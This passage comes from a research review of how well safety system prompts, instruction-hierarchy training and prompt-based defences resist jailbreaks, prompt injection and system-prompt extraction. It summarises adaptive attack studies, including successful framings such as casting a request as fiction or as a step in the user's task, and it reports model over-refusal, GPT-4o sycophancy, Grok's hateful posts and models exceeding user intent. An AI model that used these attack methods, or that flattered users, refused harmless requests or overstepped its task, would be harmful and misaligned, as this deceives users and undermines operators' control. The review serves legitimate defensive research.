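| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |

Under attack, the models did about equally badly in all four categories. The gap between results with and without an attack is large for violent crimes because the models refused almost all of the plain requests, which left many refusals for an attack to undo. A small gap can therefore mean either that the models resist attacks well or that they refused few of the plain requests.

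Three large models had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the models failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused because they recognised the form of a jailbreak.

The automated judge adds a further uncertainty. On a set of human-labelled replies, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If v is the true share of unsafe replies, those error rates would produce a measured share of

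$$0.836\,v + 0.379\,(1 - v)$$

which can't be lower than 37.9%. The benchmark's overall figures are 11% and 19%, so the judge must have made far fewer false alarms on the benchmark than on the labelled set. The labelled replies may simply have been harder to judge. In any case, the published error rates can't be used to correct the gap.

Maple and colleagues didn't test safety prompts, but their design would be suitable for doing so. In a hypothetical example, a model gives unsafe replies to 10% of plain requests and 40% of attacked ones, and a safety prompt lowers these rates to 2% and 35%. The prompt makes the model safer in both conditions, but the gap between them grows from 30 percentage points to 33. A prompt that mainly reduces unsafe replies to plain requests will look worse on this measure, which is a useful warning that it helps less against attacks. Because the benchmark's attacks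 are fixed, however, even a small gap would be little evidence of resistance to an attacker who revises them.

### Adaptive attacks on three prompt-based defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, three of which use prompts. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the twelve.

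Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching protect against prompt injection. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from outside material and tells the model which parts to attend to. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material so that the model does not overlook it. The third defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks.

#### Prompt injection

For the first two, Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the test environment for agents that use tools. They compared the benchmark's standard injection, a single fixed template, with an automated search. In the search, one language model proposes injections, another scores the results, and the most promising attempts feed into the next round, up to a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The table shows success rates for the fixed template and the adaptive search, in percentages:

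| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 → 100 | 28 → 99 | 21 → 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 → 100 | 28 → 99 | 25 → 100 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5 → 96 | 1 → 99 | 4 → 99 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 → 75 | 0 → 47 | 0 → 69 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise this as a rise in attack success from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injection. Attacks on that model succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting, so the low figure is mostly due to the training. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success rate of even the fixed template.

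The summary also leaves out GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 69% with Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break this model too, but they didn't test this. Spotlighting's reduction from 75% to 47% is the best result for a prompt in the table, and with 80 scenarios it is unlikely to be sampling error. But they ran only one search per scenario, and they note that results vary a lot between runs.

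On the other three models, neither prompt noticeably increased the number of queries the attack needed. A successful search on Gemini took a median of 13 queries without a defence and 14 with either prompt. On Meta SecAlign the median was 37 in all three conditions.

#### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants didn't know which defence they faced, if any, and produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the search had a single run.

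Attackers eventually succeeded in every scenario, although most individual submissions failed. On GPT-5 Mini with a medium reasoning setting, 0.9% of submissions got past Spotlighting and 0.2% got past Prompt Sandwiching. A tester who looked only at those rates could mistakenly conclude that the defences were nearly perfect.

Each challenge with a prompt also had a matching challenge without it. With Spotlighting, the attack success rate was higher on Gemini 2.5 Flash (43.7%, compared with 28.8% without it) and lower on Grok 4 (2.7%, compared with 10.9%). These results show no consistent benefit, and they are poor evidence that a prompt helped or hurt, because each challenge used a single task and participants differed in skill and effort.

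#### RPO under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues tested RPO on HarmBench, which Zhou and colleagues had also used. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that come closer to success, and gave it the methods section of the RPO paper. Its attacks succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 96% for a gradient-based attack.

Zhou and colleagues barely raised the attack success rate in their own adaptive test. They attacked the finished RPO defence with the same kinds of attack used to train it, and did not change them to target its weaknesses. The attacker's skill therefore matters more than whether a test counts as adaptive.

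The attacks that succeeded against the three prompts were the same types that work on undefended models. A typical successful attack on RPO presented the request as fiction, and one on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's. The second attack shows why repeating the user's request may not help, since the model can treat the attacker's task as part of that request.

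#### Limits on comparison

Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They mostly tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper, and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. RPO's 98% is for harmful text on HarmBench and Spotlighting's 99% is for hijacked agents on AgentDojo, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which prompt is better.

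Other types of defence were also weak. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains the model. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, let through 71% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also lowered the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The two prompts left that share almost unchanged on Gemini, though Spotlighting reduced it from 57% to 39% on Llama.

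### How much effort is realistic

An operator could fairly object that these attackers are unlike the people who use a shop's customer service assistant. Few customers would spend an evening trying to make it misbehave, and hardly any would train a model to do so. A company can also notice hundreds of suspicious messages and close the account. Nasr and colleagues say they aim to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break, and they don't claim to measure this everyday risk.

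This is a good reason not to read 95% as a forecast. For casual misuse, the fixed-set results may well be more accurate, and a reminder that stops most copied jailbreaks has some value. Nasr and colleagues likewise call filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

But the attacks in these tests often took little effort. An amateur could manage a median of 14 queries, and anyone who finds an attack can post it for people who lack the skill or patience to find one. Prompt injection can also bring the attacker a large reward, since one malicious web page might affect every assistant that reads it.

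The search had access to the agent's response to each attempt, an advantage that a real attacker may lack. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually can't watch a stranger's assistant read them. This protects an agent that outsiders can't use, but it gives much less protection to a public product, because an attacker can practise on it with an ordinary account.

The objection also concerns absolute success rates more than the value of the prompts. If a prompt helps against moderately determined attackers, they should succeed less often or need more effort than they would against the same model without it. On three of the four models, the prompt did neither to any useful extent. Researchers could address both concerns by plotting attack success against the number of queries, with and without the prompt. Operators could then choose the point on the plot that matches the attackers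 they expect.

### Secrets in system prompts

Some operators put passwords or access codes in the system prompt and instruct the model not to reveal them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how long one model kept following such instructions during a long adaptive attack. Keeping a secret is a different task from refusing harmful requests, but the study is relevant here because it covers several common prompt-based defences.

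The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters turned off and three invented secrets in its system prompt. The attacker, a second copy of Gemini, sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, kept what had worked best and tried new approaches when it stopped making progress. A reply scored 0.30 points for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the prompt. A defence counted as broken once a reply reached 0.90, so a reply containing all three secrets was enough.

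| Defence in the prompt | Round in which it broke | Messages sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | about 90 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 | about 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | about 840 |
| Labels giving the system prompt priority | 247 | about 2,470 |
| Security rules at both the start and end | 277 | about 2,770 |

The last of these resembles Self-Reminder more than the Prompt Sandwiching that Nasr and colleagues tested, because it repeats the rules rather than the user's request. The priority labels are only words in a prompt. Training a model to give system prompts priority is a separate defence.

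Short tests would have missed most of these failures. After 25 rounds, none of the prompts had broken, and the one with rules at both ends had leaked at most a fragment. In the longer runs, scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped to 0.90 or more in a single round.

The order of the defences is much less certain than the fact that they broke. Deep and colleagues give one breaking point for each. If two defences were equally strong and every round had the same small chance of a break, one would last at least r times as long as the other with probability

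$$\frac{2}{1 + r}$$

The longest-lasting prompt survived 5.7 times as many rounds as the shortest-lasting one. If the attacker had the same chance of success in every round, two equally strong defences would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because the chance changes as an attacker learns. Still, one run per defence isn't enough to show that priority labels are better than markers.

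#### The output filter

Deep and colleagues go further and conclude that every defence relying on the model itself eventually broke and only an output filter held. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filtered systems, but the total may be 30,000, since they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, three with the filter alone and three with all defences combined.

The test's design nearly guarantees this result, because the filter blocks any reply that contains strings from the system prompt and the score counts such strings. The filter therefore blocked almost every reply that would have counted as a leak. A reply that revealed a secret in altered form could pass the filter and still score zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the score miss paraphrased and encoded leaks, but they still call the filter's record perfect. With the filter in place, the attacker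 also received only zero scores, so its search had no partial successes to improve.

Their own data contain an exception to the claim about defences that rely on the model. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. Revealing one of the three secrets would have scored 0.30, so no reply contained any of them in recognisable form. The combination included the prompts and a filter on incoming messages that had broken in round 39 when used alone. This was a single run of 500 rounds, so it doesn't show that the combination would last for 5,000 rounds, but it does suggest that weak defences can be much stronger together than any one of them is alone.

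Six of the seven authors have addresses at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, and the abstract recommends restricting access to sensitive systems until "tools like Swept AI" have verified the defences. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at conclusions that favour buying such tests, although it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

Deep and colleagues also tested newer models without added defences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 reached full disclosure within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score, when it revealed all three secrets in one reply. The researchers attribute the difference to Claude's resistance. However, each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker or less willing attacker. A fair comparison would use the same attacker against all three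 models.

The study's safest advice is for operators to keep passwords out of the prompt and have ordinary software check permissions. This advice doesn't depend on the study's numbers, because the prompt then contains no secret for the model to reveal.

### DRO and newer models

None of these studies ran an adaptive attack on DRO, the method that trains a continuous prompt to move harmful requests towards refusal. DRO is not among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, and Zheng and colleagues' jailbreak test was not adaptive. RPO's collapse is a reason to doubt that DRO would do well, but it doesn't prove this because the two methods differ. DRO changes the prompt's vectors directly, and an attacker with only text access can't copy them or compute gradients through them. That attacker could still revise a request until the model complied, and none of these studies measured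 how long this would take.

These studies also include no adaptive test of how much an ordinary safety prompt adds to a 2026 model's resistance to harmful requests. The adaptive tests of prompts used models from 2025 or earlier, and Deep and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only without defences. Attacks succeeded less often on GPT-5 Mini, which suggests that results could differ on models with better safety training. A prompt might help these models more by building on that training, or it might add so little that its main effect is more false refusals.

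## Developers' training, tests and incidents in deployed systems

Developers have to train a model to give the system prompt priority over a user's message, because the markers that separate the two have no built-in meaning. How much a safety prompt helps therefore depends partly on this training and partly on how companies write and change the prompts in their products.

### Training models to rank instructions

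Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the extraction of system prompts may share a cause. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models often give text from users and third parties the same priority as the developer's instructions, much like an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above text from tools such as web search.

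The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. A car sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks, because that is compatible with selling cars. If the user orders it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore the order, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

Wallace and colleagues generated training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and spread these over the system and user messages. They then trained the model to respond as if the whole request had been in the system message.

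For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to respond as if the lower-ranked text weren't there. In symbols, let s be the system message, u the conflicting text and y a response that a model writes when it sees only s. The supervised part of the training then minimises

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y \mid s, u), \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid s)$$

The loss falls as the model, given both s and u, becomes more likely to write what it would have written without u.

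Translation and summarising needed a variant because the user's text in those tasks is the material to work on. The researchers collected good responses by adding a system message that told a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded responses where the injection still worked, then trained on the rest with the extra message removed. This training builds the effect of a written safety instruction into the model's weights.

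Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of the instruction hierarchy and compared it with a version that had the same training without those examples. Robustness was up to 63% higher on the main tests and up to 34% higher on kinds of attack absent from the training data. General abilities stayed about the same. However, the model refused more harmless requests in two tests, one with requests that looked like jailbreaks and one with innocent questions about the system message.

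Describing the hierarchy in a system message worked far less well than training, but adding that description to the trained model sometimes helped a little more.

The jailbreak results are harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues report that the model's robustness to jailbreaks rose by over 30% with no jailbreaks in its training data, and take this as a sign that it had internalised the hierarchy. But according to their appendix, they inserted the jailbreaks into the system message, which has top priority in the hierarchy. Unless "system message" is a mistake for "user message", the hierarchy can't explain the gain. The model may have become more likely to refuse anything that looks like an attack, which would also fit the extra false refusals.

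### OpenAI's current method

OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule for all four levels formally. Each role's instructions permit some set of responses, C. Starting from the set of all possible responses, B₀, the rule goes down the ranks and narrows the set whenever it can:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this leaves at least one response} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

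If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the formula discards the user's request. Read literally, the formula is a little too strict, because if the user asks for the PIN in French, it also discards the harmless request for French.

Guo and colleagues train this behaviour with reinforcement learning. They use simple tasks, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, so that the difficulty comes from the conflict and not from the task itself. A short Python program checks each response, which avoids relying on a judge that the model could fool. To discourage shortcuts such as refusing whenever a password comes up, the system message in some tasks states that the password isn't confidential, and refusing to give it counts as a failure.

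An attacking model without safety guardrails writes the lower-ranked message. It tests a draft on the current version of the model being trained and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The attacks get harder as the model improves.

OpenAI applied this to GPT-5-Mini and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. These are some of the scores, in percentages, where higher is better:

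| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System–user conflicts, from human red-teaming | 84 | 95 |
| Developer–user conflicts, same source | 83 | 95 |
| System–developer conflicts, same source | 86 | 86 |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections | 44 | 100 |
| Chat responses preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71 | 66 |
| Score for user preference | 46 | 40 |

OpenAI's web announcement, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists the last two rows under the heading "No capability regressions". Guo and colleagues more accurately describe these results as slight regressions.

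#### Does the training strengthen a safety prompt?

None of the training tasks ask for harmful content as HarmBench does, so the effect may not carry over to requests that do. Guo and colleagues wrote a safety specification for each category of disallowed content, put it in the system prompt and tested the models on OpenAI's set of difficult safety conversations. GPT-5-Mini-R with the specification was safer in every category than GPT-5-Mini with or without it. They report that unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% with no loss of helpfulness.

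This is some of the best evidence that a written safety prompt can work well on a recent model. But it doesn't separate the prompt's effect from the training's, since the training might have made the model safer anyway. Separating them would require safety scores for GPT-5-Mini-R without the specification. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the average safety score after the full training is 95.7%, which would leave 4.3% unsafe, so the 0.7% presumably comes from a different calculation.

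Without the anti-refusal tasks, the average safety score rose slightly, to 97.4%, but helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Written reminders helped the trained model less than the original. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message made GPT-5-Mini more robust and slightly less capable. Guo and colleagues tried five add-ons on GPT-5-Mini-R, the trained model. Two remind the model which instructions come first, and the other three use a second copy of the model to check, rewrite or choose responses. The add-ons improved robustness little and reduced capability by a larger amount, and some made both worse. A safety specification gives the model new information about what to avoid, so it could still be useful when reminders no longer help.

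#### Attackers who adapt

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models on tasks of the kind used in training, with bounties for success. Attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, although they made more attempts per assignment against GPT-5-Mini-R (52 on average, compared with 33). When a second copy of the model checked each response for violations, the success rate was 7.1%.

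These rates are per attacker, and most combinations of model and task had 17 attackers. If each had an independent 11.7% chance, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks, but a public product faces many more than 17 people. In a separate test, the researchers trained an attacking model against a frozen GPT-5-Mini-R, and the attacking model's success rate kept rising during training.

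### Benchmarks of conflicting instructions

OpenAI's tests cover its own models and partly use private data. Two public benchmarks from 2025 compare models from several developers.

#### IHEval

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples in nine tasks. In one task, the system message contains an instruction to extract the verbs from the user's text, and the text contains a request for a Spanish translation. Others involve formatting rules, password protection and misleading output from tools. Programs score all the responses.

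A model can fail such a test because it ignores the ranking or because it is bad at finding verbs. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured each model in three settings: with all the instructions in a single user message, with compatible instructions at different levels, and with conflicting ones. These are average scores for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Single message | Compatible levels | Conflicting levels |
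|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

The six models score about the same on a single message, but their scores differ widely when instructions conflict. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest of the six without a hierarchy and lowest with a conflict, so a model that follows instructions well doesn't necessarily choose well between conflicting ones. GPT-4o's lead probably comes from OpenAI's hierarchy training, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

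Wording had a large effect, although the ranking of the instructions should have determined which one the models followed. In the text generation task, models averaged 28.3 when both instructions were mildly worded. A stricter system instruction raised this to 50.6, and a stricter user instruction lowered it to 10.4. The position of the conflict also mattered. In conversations with several turns, the average was 79.6 without a conflict, 59.5 when the conflict was in the previous turn, and 17.7 when the user's latest message also contradicted the system message.

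Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a paragraph that states the hierarchy, but this raised Llama 3.1 70B's average only from 14.0 to 17.1 and lowered GPT-4o's tool-use scores from 63.2 to 56.0. This agrees with what Wallace and colleagues found. It matters for safety prompts that end with a line such as "these rules override anything the user says", because a model that hasn't been trained to follow the hierarchy may have no learned behavior for that line to trigger.

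The low scores on IHEval don't necessarily mean that a model will behave unsafely. The benchmark contains no jailbreaks, and a model loses points for asking the user which instruction to follow, which is often reasonable in a real product.

*Control Illusion* (2025) reports similar failures in six models, even for simple formatting conflicts. The models also favoured certain kinds of constraint, whichever message they came from.

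#### RealGuardrails

Most benchmark instructions are simpler than those in real products. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from public assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat for *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*. The prompts had an average of 5.1 guardrails each, meaning rules with a clear pass or fail. For example, one prompt required the assistant to play a duck in Baltimore harbour and never use human language.

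Their benchmark, RealGuardrails, uses 14 edited prompts. In 239 handwritten cases, the user's message either fits the guardrails or plainly conflicts with them. Another 504 cases try to distract the model by filling the conversation with examples of an unrelated task. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with the researchers' own labels 94% of the time. Guo and colleagues later ran the same two sets on GPT-5-Mini, which gives a rough idea of progress. The figures are percentages of cases passed:

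| Model | Handwritten | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training by Mu and colleagues | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 |
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 82 | 88 |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 89 | 95 |

The trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the much larger R1 on every benchmark in the study. R1's chat template puts the system message in front of the conversation with no marker of its own, so Mu and colleagues infer that following system prompts wasn't a priority for DeepSeek.

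The first stage of training used examples of good responses, and the second used pairs of a good and a bad response. With the first stage alone, Llama's score on the distractors fell from 61.9% to 29.2%, so the contrast with bad responses seems to have been important.

Mu and colleagues also found a way to strengthen a system prompt without training. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, with and without the system prompt, and the method exaggerates the difference:

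$$\ell = \ell_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}})$$

Here ℓ is the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary model, and a higher value gives the system prompt more influence. Using a higher value raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the handwritten cases from 47.3% to 57.7%, but added little to the trained version's score. It also requires running the model twice for every token.

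A prompt can also fail simply because it has too many rules. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 simple, non-conflicting if-then rules to a prompt for an adventure game and tested it without attackers. The pass rate of every model they tested, including o3-mini, approached zero as the number of rules grew. Those models are now old, but a safety section with twelve headings, like Google Cloud's sample, could fail in the same way.

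### Results for newer models

Developers have an interest in good results for their own models, so tests by another developer are useful. In 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models alongside its own and found that the Claude models were the best at avoiding conflicts between system and user messages, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) points out that existing training sets lack cases where two messages pursue different goals rather than disagree over a constraint such as format, and that current models handle these cases poorly. The researchers generated 9,544 pairs of better and worse responses to fill the gap. Agents also have to read from many sources that deserve different amounts of trust. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the usual method of assigning trust by a few role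 labels that developers fix during training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on a five-level hierarchy and treats violations near the top as more serious.

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a model, cover more recent systems but can be hard to interpret. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi complains about one test in that model's card, on which GPT-5.4-Thinking scored 99.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what the test measures, and 99.8% looks too high for a realistic test. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that observing no failures in the alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

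A model can also go beyond what the user wants when no messages conflict. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed the user's intent in agentic coding. Better ranking of instructions wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

Outside audits partly check whether models follow their developers' published rules for behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models this way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. The two sets of rules differ, so the scores don't show which model behaves better.

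### Default prompts: Llama 2 and Mistral

Meta and Mistral both had to decide whether a safety prompt should be on by default. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a long safety prompt on by default, then turned it off by default in August. In its update notes, Meta cited complaints about false refusals, which it attributed to overly broad instructions to be cautious. It kept the prompt as an example for anyone who wanted to experiment.

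The complaints showed that the prompt got in the way of ordinary use, which Meta's own testing before release had not prevented. They couldn't show how often this happened, because people post silly refusals online but not normal answers. In a controlled comparison, Röttger and colleagues found that removing the prompt more than halved full refusals of XSTest's harmless requests. The remaining refusals came from the model's training, which an edit to the prompt could not change.

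Developers could turn on Mistral's optional safety prompt with a setting in its API. Mistral's 2023 paper on Mistral 7B reports that the model declined all 175 harmful requests it was tested on when given the prompt. The paper also reports that the model's score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 6.84 without a system prompt to 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with Llama 2's.

Independent tests of Mistral's safety prompt had worse results. With the prompt, Zheng and colleagues still got harmful replies to nearly a third of their harmful questions, and Röttger and colleagues found that it increased false refusals on XSTest. Mistral's perfect score could still be correct for its own 175 requests, but it doesn't reliably predict how the model will respond to other requests or to users who ask again.

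### The Grok incidents

The clearest public failures involving system prompts concern Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

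In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code outside the language model. The update, which was active for 16 hours, had added old instructions to the prompt. These included instructions to be blunt, not to fear offending people, and to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, they made Grok go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

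Both changes came from the operator's side, not from an attack by a user. A model trained to respect the instruction hierarchy should obey instructions from that source, so better hierarchy training would not have prevented these failures and might have made them worse.

The July instructions also didn't mention hatred or ask for harmful content. An instruction about tone apparently weakened a safeguard that nobody meant to remove. The incident shows an effect on real users, which no test set can do, but the explanation comes only from xAI. The company said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, but it gave no figures comparing Grok's answers to the same posts with and without them. Outsiders also can't tell how much the model's training contributed.

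Publishing the prompts helped outsiders a little. Reporters could see that, shortly before the July posts, xAI had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it then removed the line. xAI's later explanation quoted other instructions. Outsiders also learn of incidents like these because Grok replies in public. They might never learn of a similar fault in a company's private customer service chat.

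### Fast edits and their risks

The main practical argument for prompts is that developers can change them much faster than they can retrain a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, partly because of a new training signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI says it changed the system prompt on the Sunday night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old model on the Monday, which took about a day.

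Developers also use prompts to adjust behaviour that isn't dangerous. GPT-6 Astra sometimes stops to ask a question when the user would prefer it to carry on, and OpenAI publishes text that developers can add to their prompts to address this.

Such corrections are usually partial. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of unintended habits that models pick up from their training data, searched for these habits in Claude models with and without Anthropic's published system prompts. The prompts greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

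A prompt can be changed quickly, which is useful in an emergency but also lets one person undo a safeguard in minutes, as happened at xAI in May. Changing a model's weights takes a training run and usually several people, which gives someone a chance to object. An operator can get some of that protection by handling the prompt like other critical code, with a second person's approval, a record of changes and a quick way to restore the previous version.

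Review alone would probably not have caught the July problem, because an instruction to match the tone of a conversation seems harmless. Testing the complete prompt on hostile threads before release might have caught it. Such tests should also include harmless requests, since even a sentence meant to reduce false refusals can increase them.
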